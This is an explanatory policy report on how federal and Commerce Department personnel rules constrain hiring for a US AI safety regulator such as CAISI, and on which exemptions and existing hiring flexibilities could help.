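# Exempting an AI safety regulator's staff from its parent department's personnel rules

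## What personnel rules apply to a regulator inside a commerce department

A regulator inside a US cabinet department hires its staff under two layers of rules. Congress wrote the first for the whole federal government, mostly in title 5 of the United States Code, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, fills in the details by regulation. The department adds the second layer, which consists of its personnel policies, its delegations of authority, and the approvals it requires before a bureau may advertise a job or make an offer.

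Between 2024 and 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would give the Department of Commerce new duties over advanced AI, in some cases through a new regulator or evaluation center. Some of the proposals would also let that body hire and pay technical experts outside parts of title 5. Such a provision loosens the government-wide personnel rules but leaves the department's own rules in place unless the bill also addresses them.

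### The government-wide layer

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters. In 1881, a man who believed the new administration owed him a job shot President James Garfield. Two years later, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required applicants for some federal jobs to take competitive exams. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 established most of the civil service's current structure.

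The competitive service descends directly from the 1883 law. It consists of the jobs that agencies fill through open competition under the standard title 5 procedures, and it is meant to stop officials from giving public jobs to friends and party workers. When a bureau wants to hire a machine-learning engineer, a manager writes a description of the duties, and a personnel specialist matches it to an occupation and a grade under OPM's standards. The agency advertises the post, checks each applicant against the qualification requirements and rates those who pass. Veterans' preference then puts eligible veterans ahead of other applicants with comparable ratings. The manager chooses from the resulting list and cannot hire a better engineer who never applied.

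Competitive hiring suits some jobs badly. Congress has long barred OPM from examining applicants for attorney posts, and competitive rating is a poor way for a cabinet secretary to choose a confidential assistant. Such jobs belong to the excepted service, which covers posts that a statute, the president or OPM has taken out of the standard competitive procedures. The exception concerns how the agency hires, so an employee in an excepted job may well still receive ordinary federal pay.

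Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each and a legal ceiling that Congress ties to the pay scale for senior political appointees. The grade depends on the duties of the job, so two people who do the same work at the same level should earn about the same at any agency, and a manager cannot reward a favorite or outbid another agency simply by naming a higher salary. This also makes the schedule slow to follow the market. If private employers double their pay for one specialty, the federal grade stays the same because the duties have not changed.

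The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes the personnel regulations, sets the classification and qualification standards, and audits how agencies use the powers it delegates to them. Without a central body, each department would interpret the law for itself, and the same job would carry different terms in different departments.

The hiring procedures are based on the merit system principles, nine standards that Congress added to title 5 in 1978. Under them, agencies should select people on ability after fair and open competition, give equal pay for work of equal value, and protect employees against favoritism, partisan coercion and reprisal for whistleblowing. Because Congress enacted the principles separately from the procedures, a statute can exempt a group of jobs from the procedures and leave the principles in force.

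"Exempt from title 5" is an imprecise phrase because title 5 has separate chapters on appointment, classification, pay, performance, discipline and dismissal, leave, and labor relations. A hiring exemption lets an agency appoint or pay certain staff without following some of these chapters, but the rest still apply. An engineer hired without competition, at a salary above the General Schedule, may have the same right to appeal a dismissal as a colleague hired under the ordinary rules, or none, depending on which provisions the exemption lists.

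### The department's layer

Title 5 mostly assigns personnel powers and duties to the heads of agencies, and for a bureau in Commerce the head of the agency is the Secretary of Commerce. The title lets a department head make rules for the conduct of the department and its employees. OPM also delegates personnel authority to agency heads, who may pass it down. A 1950 reorganization plan moved nearly all the functions that Commerce's officers and bureaus then held to the Secretary, who could delegate them back. Commerce does much of this delegation through standing internal orders, which the Secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

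A bureau chief with a good candidate and the money to hire may comply with every OPM regulation and still have to wait for the department. The department can freeze hiring, hold back a vacancy, or send senior appointments to a review panel. It can also require that recruitment bonuses be approved several levels above the manager who wants to pay them. The secretary has ordinary reasons for these controls, such as answering to Congress for the whole department, keeping it within its budget, and preventing bureaus from bidding against each other for staff.

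The department also keeps power over employees after they are hired. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes a recent case from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls on advanced chips. After members of Secretary Howard Lutnick's regular security detail quit, Commerce reassigned some of the bureau's agents to protect him. The bureau has fewer than 200 special agents, and two former officials said three or four served on the detail at a time. Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited credible threats against the Secretary. Freedom to hire the agents outside the civil service rules would not have kept them in the bureau. Title 5 lets department heads detail employees from one bureau to another, and an exemption that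 covers only appointment and pay does not remove that power.

### Independence of staff, of budget and from removal

People who call a regulator independent may mean any of three things. The president or secretary can remove its head only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty; it controls its own money, usually by collecting fees that it can spend without an annual appropriation; or it chooses, pays and manages its own staff. The subject here is the third, personnel autonomy, which neither of the others guarantees. For example, a head who is protected from removal without cause may still need the department's signature on every job offer, and a regulator with a large fee income may still have to pay its engineers on the General Schedule.

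A regulator inside a department can have some control of its budget and wide freedom from title 5 while its director has no power to appoint staff. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have let the director of an AI center in Commerce collect fees and spend them without further appropriation. It would also have exempted the center's technical experts from the usual law on appointment, classification and pay. But the Secretary would have appointed both the staff and the director, who had no stated protection from removal.

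Any such provision therefore raises two questions, whether title 5 governs the hire and whether the department controls it, and the answers can combine in four ways.

| | The department controls staffing | The regulator controls its own staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Title 5 applies | The ordinary position of a bureau. It recruits, grades and pays under government-wide law, and the department decides which posts it may fill and who may approve an offer. | The regulator's head decides whom to hire and when, without the department's approval, but must still advertise, rate applicants and pay on the government-wide scale. |
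| A statute lifts parts of title 5 | The body can appoint experts quickly and pay them more, but the power to do so belongs to the secretary or to someone the secretary names. A department that is slow or unwilling can leave the exemption unused. | The regulator runs its own personnel system for the exempt posts. It can move fastest here, and neither OPM's procedures nor the department's review stands in the way of a bad appointment. |

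A hiring exemption moves an agency down this table. For the agency to move across, the statute must specify who holds the appointing power and whether the department may attach conditions to its use. Agencies rarely fit one cell exactly. An exemption may cover 20 experts but not the lawyers and administrators who work with them, and a department may give up approval of individual hires but keep control of the total number.

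### CAISI and the new duties

The question has become practical because of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that evaluates AI models for the US government and works on voluntary standards for their security. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within Commerce. Its director reports to the director of NIST, who is also an under secretary of Commerce and reports to the Secretary. NIST already departs from the standard personnel system in places, most visibly by using broad pay bands instead of the 15 grades for most of its staff, but as a Commerce agency it is still subject to the department's own personnel rules.

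The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and Secretary Lutnick renamed it by announcement in June 2025. Congress had never formally authorized it as of FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (2026), so it has no statutory staffing rights to assert against the secretary. It is also small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

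The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would give Commerce much greater duties. The department would set minimum requirements for the safety plans of companies that train the most powerful models, receive their incident reports, and license the outside organizations that assess them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of regulations that would be due within 180 days of enactment. Commerce would need staff with enough technical knowledge to write those rules and to notice when a company's report is wrong, and the deadline would leave little time to recruit them.

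### Where the bills stood at the start of December 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The most developed proposals of 2026 come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released the Great American AI Act draft on June 4. They later split it up because it ran to 269 pages and fell within the jurisdiction of as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The parts relevant to staffing ended up in separate bills.

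One bill would put CAISI into statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. Under the substitute text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Secretary would set up the center through an under secretary, which keeps the existing chain of command. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then another to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Roll Call reports that he withdrew both because the right funding level and number of experts were not yet clear. Saxena reports that, as of September 17, none of the bills that had cleared the committee had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

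The regulatory provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, finds that the bill creates this official only through a line in its definitions, and that no section sets up an office, authorizes money or grants hiring authority. If that reading is right, the regulator would start in the top left cell of the table.

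That version is out of date because Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the revised bill would establish an Office of AI Security within Commerce and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revised text had not appeared by November 29, when the same outlet published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It was still unclear whether the new office would have a hiring exemption and who would hold it.

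Other members of Congress would divide the work differently. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have Commerce write rules for powerful models and the National Security Agency review the models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in consultation with Commerce, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the current bills, Commerce is the most likely department to house a frontier AI regulator, but Congress has not decided.

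Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), while the White House stays Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

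## Finding out which rules obstruct technical hiring

A hiring exemption helps only if it lifts the rules that keep good candidates out. Some of the delay in federal hiring comes from statute, but much of it comes from OPM's regulations, presidential orders, departmental approvals or a lack of money, and an exemption from title 5 doesn't change several of these. Following one hire from start to finish shows where each rule applies.

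### One hire, step by step

Suppose a new AI office in the Commerce Department, outside NIST and its special pay bands, wants to hire a machine-learning evaluator who can design a test for a dangerous capability and judge whether a developer's own test was sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the usual hiring process.

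The office first needs permission to fill the post. An executive order of October 2025 requires each agency to set up a strategic hiring committee to approve the filling of every vacancy. The order followed a government-wide hiring freeze that President Trump imposed on January 20, 2025, and extended twice. A bureau in Commerce would need approval from the department's committee, even if the bureau were exempt from title 5's hiring procedures.

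The manager then needs a position description and a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the skills they require. OPM requires the analysis, and agency staff write it. They can reuse an old one for a familiar job but must write a new one for a post unlike any other in the agency. OPM is preparing standard descriptions for the most common federal occupations, but these will probably not help with this post.

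Title 5 requires agencies to classify their jobs, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) defines the occupations. A personnel specialist has to fit an AI evaluator into a category such as computer science, data science or information technology, none of which OPM wrote with AI evaluation in mind. The choice matters because OPM has long required computer scientists to hold a degree with a set amount of mathematics, while information technology specialists can qualify on experience alone. A self-taught researcher with a strong record could therefore qualify as an information technology specialist but not as a computer scientist. OPM imposes the degree requirement under an exception in Title 5, which generally forbids minimum education requirements but allows them for scientific, technical and professional jobs that need them.

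The agency must advertise the post on USAJOBS, the government's job site. The law requires public notice, and OPM's regulations list 18 items the announcement must contain. The Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued in May 2025, added four essay questions for most grades. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, which could put off someone who wants a nonpartisan testing job.

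Human-resources staff then screen the applications, first for eligibility and then for qualifications. Eligibility usually requires US citizenship, which excludes many machine-learning researchers who work in the country. For years, staff usually assessed qualifications with a questionnaire on which applicants rated their own skills, often from one to five, so a confident beginner could outscore a modest expert. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied only on such a questionnaire and a résumé review by human-resources staff.

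No statute ever required self-rating. In the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, Congress told OPM to shift agencies to tests of actual skill, and the Merit Hiring Plan bars agencies from ranking applicants by self-assessment without OPM's permission. But OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) puts the share of positions filled with competency-based assessments at about 20% in fiscal 2024, and sets targets of 75% for fiscal 2026 and 100% for 2027. Anyone who cites the questionnaire as a reason for an exemption should first check whether Commerce still uses it.

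The agency ranks the applicants who pass. A rule that OPM made final in September 2025 lets the agency set a passing score and send the manager a sufficient number of people who score above it. Veterans' preference, which is required by statute, applies at this stage, and a manager needs approval to pass over a veteran. The preference obstructs technical hiring most when the earlier screening was weak. If self-ratings have put 40 unsuitable applicants in the top group, the veterans among them rank ahead of the one real expert.

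The manager receives the resulting list of eligible candidates, called a certificate, and interviews people from it. The Congressional Research Service says internal agency policy governs this stage more than statute or regulation does, including how many people to interview and what to ask them. If nobody on the certificate can do the job, the manager can return it unused and start again. This happened often enough that only half of the technical-expert jobs posted on USAJOBS led to a hire, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*.

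When the regulator makes an offer, the salary can't exceed the legal ceiling, which is far below what AI companies offer, and a recruitment bonus may need the department's approval. The candidate then needs to pass a suitability check, which determines whether past conduct makes the person unfit for federal work, and perhaps get a security clearance. OPM regulations and presidential orders govern this vetting, which also applies to people hired outside the competitive service. The Performance Accountability Council is the interagency body that oversees vetting. Its progress report, *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, gives an average investigation time of 44 days for a Secret clearance and 57 for Top Secret by the end of March 2026. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which may well include researchers who have lived or worked abroad.

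### How long it takes

Across all kinds of jobs, the average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, the baseline for OPM's 80-day target. At that pace, an office that began recruiting on the day the FRONTIER Act became law would get its first evaluator 79 days before the bill's 180-day deadline for regulations.

OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* come from 24 large agencies. OPM counts the calendar days from when the agency validates the manager's hiring need and opens the action in its system until the candidate accepts a tentative offer, and until the person starts work. The Federation of American Scientists splits the 101 days into 55 before acceptance and 46 after. Competitive examining falls entirely within the first 55. Even if an exemption removed all 55 days, which none could, the average hire would still wait more than six weeks for vetting, paperwork and notice to a previous employer.

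The average also omits the delays that may matter most to a new technical office. It doesn't count any weeks spent getting approval for the vacancy or writing an unfamiliar position description before the hiring action opens. It also excludes searches that end without a hire, since OPM averages over completed hires. Agencies can also measure differently. The inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that in fiscal 2024 GAO left some data out of its time-to-hire figure and was inconsistent about when the process began (Newhouse 2026, *The watchdog gets watched*). A committee that wants to know whether Commerce is slow at hiring AI staff should ask for the department's figures for computer and data scientists, including the dates of the original requests and the searches that failed.

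### Trials of expert screening

The best evidence on technical hiring comes from a change that needed no new law. In January 2019 the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, and OPM began testing "subject matter expert qualification assessments." Human-resources staff ordinarily decide who is qualified. In the trials, people who already did the work wrote the criteria with those staff, read the résumés and interviewed applicants by phone. Only applicants who passed counted as qualified, and the agency then applied veterans' preference. The U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* states the hypothesis that managers would receive better certificates (lists of eligible applicants) and choose more people from them.

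The first round involved two agencies, and others followed. The U.S. Digital Service reports these totals for the trials and later hiring rounds since 2019:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,450 | |
| Qualified after expert assessment | 933 | 14% |
| Selected by a manager | 406 | 44% |
| Accepted an offer | 274 | 67% |

These hires came from 17 hiring actions, or about 16 per action, which is a very good result compared with a record in which half of technical announcements led to no hires. *CX hiring pilot* describes a smaller pooled round, in which several agencies hired from one list for customer-experience jobs at grades 13 to 15. Agencies had selected 22 of the 44 people who qualified, and 17 of those selected had accepted.

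The trials had no randomized comparison group. The participating agencies wanted to change and had help from a specialist team, and in several rounds many agencies could choose from one pool, which raises the number of selections regardless of how candidates are screened. The totals show that expert screening can fill technical jobs under the competitive rules, but not how much of the improvement came from the experts. Better screening also has limits, since a third of the selections did not end in an accepted offer. Pay, delay and competing offers are all plausible causes, but the published totals do not include the causes.

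The U.S. Digital Service's *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments* recommends the method for technical posts at grade 12 and above with at least five vacancies, presumably because the experts' time is expensive. A regulator that hires evaluators one at a time would have to pool its searches with other agencies. At first, it would also have no experts of its own to screen applicants, so it would need to borrow them from NIST or elsewhere.

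### The staffing record of the AI Safety Institute and CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By February 20, 2025, neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent leader, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body.

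That month the press reported that the new administration intended to dismiss all of NIST's probationary employees, who were still in the trial period that follows a federal appointment. Lawfare warned that the plan covered experts working on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 semiconductor law, and that the government would lose people who had helped build the US lead in AI. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its recruits from outside government were probably on probation. The reports described a plan and do not establish how many people the institute lost. Secretary Lutnick reorganized the institute as CAISI in June.

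Public sources are clearer about the center's budget than its headcount. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

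The center then lost two directors in 2026. Commerce hired one in April and fired him within days, ABC News reports. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the same month and resigned in July, Commerce confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his own job, and the center still had no permanent leader on November 8.

The center's work and reporting line changed as well. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing the results of its model evaluations (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that in the spring Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage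 the center. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

### How much the personnel rules explain

The competitive hiring procedures explain very little of that record. Commerce appointed two directors within a month, so slow appointment was not the problem for that position. The hiring rules did not cause the firing, the resignation or the halt in publication, all of which give a strong candidate reason to hesitate. An evaluator who wants to publish findings would probably care more about the halt in publication than about the USAJOBS application form.

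Funding is a harder limit than hiring procedure. An agency cannot use a faster procedure to fill a post it cannot fund, and CAISI's budget stayed flat for three years while the field it studies grew enormously. FedScoop reports that Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center needed more resources and that the experts it wants could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to bring them in for short "tours of duty." Permission to pay above the General Schedule would let the center compete for a few people, but on the present budget every high salary would reduce the number of staff it could employ.

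The effect of political uncertainty is harder to measure. OPM expected about 317,000 employees to leave the government in 2025, more than 90% of them through voluntary programs and ordinary attrition. By spring 2026 the administration was recruiting again, and its budget proposal would have increased staff at Commerce, according to The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again*. Jacqueline Simon of the largest federal employees' union told the paper that anyone who returned would start again on probation, without the rights of a permanent employee. A newly hired AI evaluator would also start on probation.

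OPM's director, Scott Kupor, doubts that this deters young people. FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people's approach to work* describes a House hearing at which Representative Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, told him that the government had very substantially undermined the stability of its jobs. Kupor replied that young people want to learn and advance among capable colleagues. He also said that they do not think about 40-year careers. The article also cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 younger workers, 14% of whom named stability as their main career goal. The survey covered workers around the world and in every field, so it is weak evidence about people who can choose between Commerce and an AI company. Kupor may be right that such people will accept a two-year post, but they may still be unwilling to risk dismissal after two months.

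Security clearances add weeks to hiring for the posts that need them. They matter most for evaluators who handle classified threat information, and much less for staff who write rules or read companies' safety plans. An office can reduce this delay by requiring a clearance only where the work needs one.

Some reformers think the existing rules are workable but agencies use them badly. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* argues that the tools for improvement already exist, and asks agencies to share lists of candidates and expand expert screening. The Federation of American Scientists found that 26% of hiring managers in fiscal 2024 did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them. Agencies can also be too cautious. According to Executive Gov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, OPM's chief information officer complained in 2026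 that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which brings extra safeguards, even though government policy did not require them to. If this view is right, Congress could get much of what it wants by paying for good recruiters and insisting that Commerce use expert screening.

U.S. Digital Service's *SMEQA initial pilots final report* says many hiring managers go to great lengths to avoid the competitive process, and Federal News Network describes them turning to direct hire and other exceptions. A procedure that works only with a specialist team's support is poorly suited to an office that has 180 days to write its first rules. Better screening also doesn't raise the pay ceiling, and a manager who knows every flexibility may still have to wait for the department's committee.

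The reformers have the stronger case on screening, where the trials produced hundreds of hires without an exemption, but a weak one on pay, which Congress caps by statute. At CAISI, budget and leadership seem to have been bigger obstacles than personnel rules, though they can hide a hiring problem that would appear once the money arrived. A regulator that had to grow from a few dozen people to a few hundred would have much more trouble with the hiring rules than CAISI has had.

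A committee can test whether personnel rules obstruct hiring by asking Commerce how many funded technical posts are vacant. If few are, money is the limit and a hiring exemption will change little. If many are, it can then ask how each search ended. Hiring certificates that list no qualified candidate suggest bad screening, refused offers suggest low pay or mistrust of the employer, and hiring requests that were never posted on USAJOBS suggest that the department is the obstacle. If many people resign after being hired, that would need a different remedy.

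### Where each obstacle comes from

The last column assumes an exemption that covers title 5's rules on appointment, classification and pay.

| Obstacle | Source | Would the exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approval for each vacancy | Department policy, under a presidential order | No |
| No job category for AI evaluation | OPM rule | Yes |
| Degree requirements | OPM rule, which title 5 permits | Yes |
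| Public notice and competitive ranking | Statute, with details in OPM rules | Yes |
| Self-rated questionnaires | Department policy; OPM now restricts them | Yes, but the department can already stop using them |
| Veterans' preference | Statute | Only if the text clearly includes it |
| Pay ceiling | Statute | Yes, up to any new cap |
| Approval of recruitment bonuses | Department policy, within OPM rules | Not the department's approval |
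| Suitability and security checks | OPM rules and presidential orders | No |
| Too few funded posts | Money | No |

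## Using the exceptions that already exist

Under current law, a Commerce bureau can skip competitive ranking for many AI jobs, borrow researchers from universities and pay a few people more than the General Schedule allows. Much of this needs approval from OPM or the department. These exceptions do far more to speed up hiring than to raise pay.

### Direct hire for AI jobs

OPM can grant direct-hire authority for competitive-service jobs when candidates are very scarce or an agency has a critical need to fill them. The agency can then hire any qualified applicant without rating and ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists a government-wide authority for AI-related jobs at grades 9 to 15. It has no limit on the number of hires and runs until December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner. OPM issued it in December 2023 to support President Biden's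 executive order on AI, and kept it after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The grant covers computer scientists, computer engineers, data scientists, operations researchers, information technology specialists, and management and program analysts, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The analyst category could include people who write AI rules or read companies' safety plans.

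An office that used the grant to hire a machine-learning evaluator would still have to advertise on USAJOBS and give priority to certain displaced federal workers. The candidate would still have to meet the qualification standard, including any degree requirement, and pass the suitability check. Most new hires also serve a year on probation, and the salary is the same as for any other hire. But weak screening would no longer prevent the manager from selecting the one real expert among the applicants.

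A bureau gets this authority through its department. For example, the Interior Department's personnel bulletin *PB 24-02 Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* put OPM's AI authorities into effect for its bureaus. If a Commerce regulator wanted direct hire for an occupation outside the government-wide lists, the request to OPM would have to come from the Secretary, the department's chief human capital officer or a headquarters official with delegated power, not from the regulator's own head.

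OPM asks for evidence to support such a request, including the number of vacancies, the quality of past applicants and the reasons candidates gave for declining offers. A new law can also help show a critical need. OPM's example is a Medicare statute that two agencies cited when requesting direct-hire authority for several occupations. The FRONTIER Act, with its 180-day deadlines, would give Commerce a strong basis for a request.

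The Executive Office of the President reported in April 2024 that agencies used direct hire for about 30% of their AI job announcements in the first months after Biden's order. That count began two months before the AI-specific direct-hire authority existed, so it probably understates later use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that direct hire makes it easier to choose a candidate, but that attracting suitable candidates is now harder than choosing among them.

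### Schedule A and term appointments

Direct hire works only in the competitive service. OPM can place positions in Schedule A, a category of the excepted service, when ordinary examining is impractical. An agency can then recruit a particular person without competitive ranking.

OPM sets the terms of each Schedule A authority, including how long an appointment may last. In 2023 it let agencies use Schedule A to hire temporary AI staff for up to four years and to change the usual qualification requirements, which would help a bureau hire self-taught researchers who lack a computer science degree. But OPM created that authority to carry out the Biden order, which has since been repealed, so a bureau that wants to use it should first ask OPM whether it is still in effect.

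OPM could also write a new Schedule A authority for AI evaluators, or for a whole AI regulator, without action by Congress. A later OPM director could withdraw it just as easily. An existing Schedule A authority for emergencies lets an agency hire anyone able to do the work for up to 60 days.

Under Schedule A, most excepted jobs are still subject to General Schedule pay, vetting and a modified form of veterans' preference. An employee who wants a permanent competitive-service job when the appointment ends must usually compete for it.

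A term appointment changes only how long a job lasts. An agency can decide on its own to use one, and usually fills the post through competition or direct hire. Most terms can last up to four years. Since 2023, OPM has allowed up to ten years for certain science and technology posts, to staff long projects that are unlikely to become permanent, according to Government Executive (2024). A term would suit a five-year program to build a set of model tests, but it is a poor fit for inspectors, whose work has no end date. Term appointments also let an office with uncertain funding hire without promising a permanent job.

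### Special rates and critical position pay

In a December 2025 memo, OPM reminded departments that they could use most pay flexibilities without its approval. The main exceptions are special salary rates and critical position pay (Hinton 2025, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*).

A special rate is a higher pay table for an occupation, grade or place where agencies struggle to recruit or keep staff. OPM approves the table, and everyone in the category receives the higher rate, with no limit on their number. The law allows special rates up to 30% above the top of a grade's normal range, but not above the General Schedule's pay ceiling. A special rate can therefore raise a junior data scientist's pay significantly, but it cannot raise the pay of a senior engineer who has already reached the ceiling.

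Critical position pay can exceed that ceiling. A department asks OPM for it one post at a time, and OPM consults the White House budget office before deciding. The job must require extremely high expertise and be critical to an important part of the agency's mission, and the higher salary must be necessary to recruit or keep an exceptional person. The salary can match a cabinet secretary's, or exceed it if the president approves in writing. The law allows no more than 800 such posts across the government at a time. This could cover a regulator's chief scientist and perhaps a few team leaders, but it would be a slow and uncertain way to pay a whole evaluation staff. It also doesn't change the hiring procedure, so the agency must still recruit the person by some other route.

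### Borrowing staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets an agency borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits. The agency and the home institution sign an agreement for up to two years and can extend it for another two. OPM does not approve individual assignments, and the law does not limit their number.

The loan avoids competitive hiring and, in many cases, the federal pay ceiling. A professor can stay on the university's payroll at their university salary while the agency reimburses all, part or none of the cost. Federal conflict-of-interest rules still apply, as does any security vetting the work requires.

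The Act's main weakness for an AI regulator is that it does not cover employees of private companies, where most people who have trained frontier models work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program for company staff, but Congress would have to extend it to Commerce. Loans are also temporary, and borrowed experts usually take what the agency has learned with them when they leave.

An agency can appoint outside experts part-time as special government employees, who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The America First Policy Institute wants to use these appointments to build a "Tech Force Reserve". A reservist could advise on the design of a test, but someone who still worked for an AI developer could hardly help judge that developer's safety plan.

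Fellowships vary in who employs the fellow. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, hires Presidential Innovation Fellows for a year and U.S. Digital Corps fellows for two, then lends them to other agencies. Fellows in both programs are federal employees and can do ordinary federal work. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

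A fellow paid by an outside organization might never become a federal employee, which limits what the fellow can do. Federal policy reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as making a binding decision about a company, for federal officials. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Todd Young introduced in February, would require both the fellow and the agency head to certify that the fellow will not perform such functions. It would also require the agency's inspector general to audit the arrangement every year and report who was paying each fellow. Even without that bill, a regulator would be wise to keep outside fellows away from licensing and enforcement.

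Commerce could also put some of the technical work outside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research center, which would be run by a contractor and could recruit without the federal hiring and pay rules. Commerce already sponsors a center of this kind for cybersecurity. The new center could evaluate models and develop test methods, but the regulator would still need its own staff to interpret the results and decide how to act on them. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, so a new one would not help with rules due in six months.

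### What NIST can do that other bureaus cannot

NIST has its own personnel system and, until August 2027, can hire a few experts outside the usual law. A new regulator elsewhere in Commerce would not automatically have either advantage.

Congress ordered the personnel system as an experiment in 1986 and later made it permanent. It divides staff into four career paths, including one for scientists and engineers, and each path has up to five pay bands. For scientists, band III corresponds roughly to General Schedule grades 11 and 12, band IV to grades 13 and 14, and band V to grade 15. A manager can offer a starting salary anywhere in the band, and annual raises depend on performance rather than length of service. A good evaluator can therefore get a large raise without waiting for a promotion or a new job description. However, the maximum pay in the top band is about the same as the maximum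 on the General Schedule.

NIST also has its own direct-hire authority. According to ExecutiveGov (2019), NIST expanded it in 2019 to cover senior scientific and engineering jobs in bands III to V, which it classed as having a critical shortage of candidates.

In 1998, Commerce began a departmental experiment that copied much of NIST's design, including broad pay bands and raises linked to performance. Now called the Commerce Alternative Personnel System, it covers parts of several bureaus, including the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The important difference is that NIST manages its own system under a law written for NIST, while the department manages the wider one and has extended it to more offices. A new AI office outside NIST would start on the General Schedule unless Commerce brought it into the departmental system or Congress gave it a different one.

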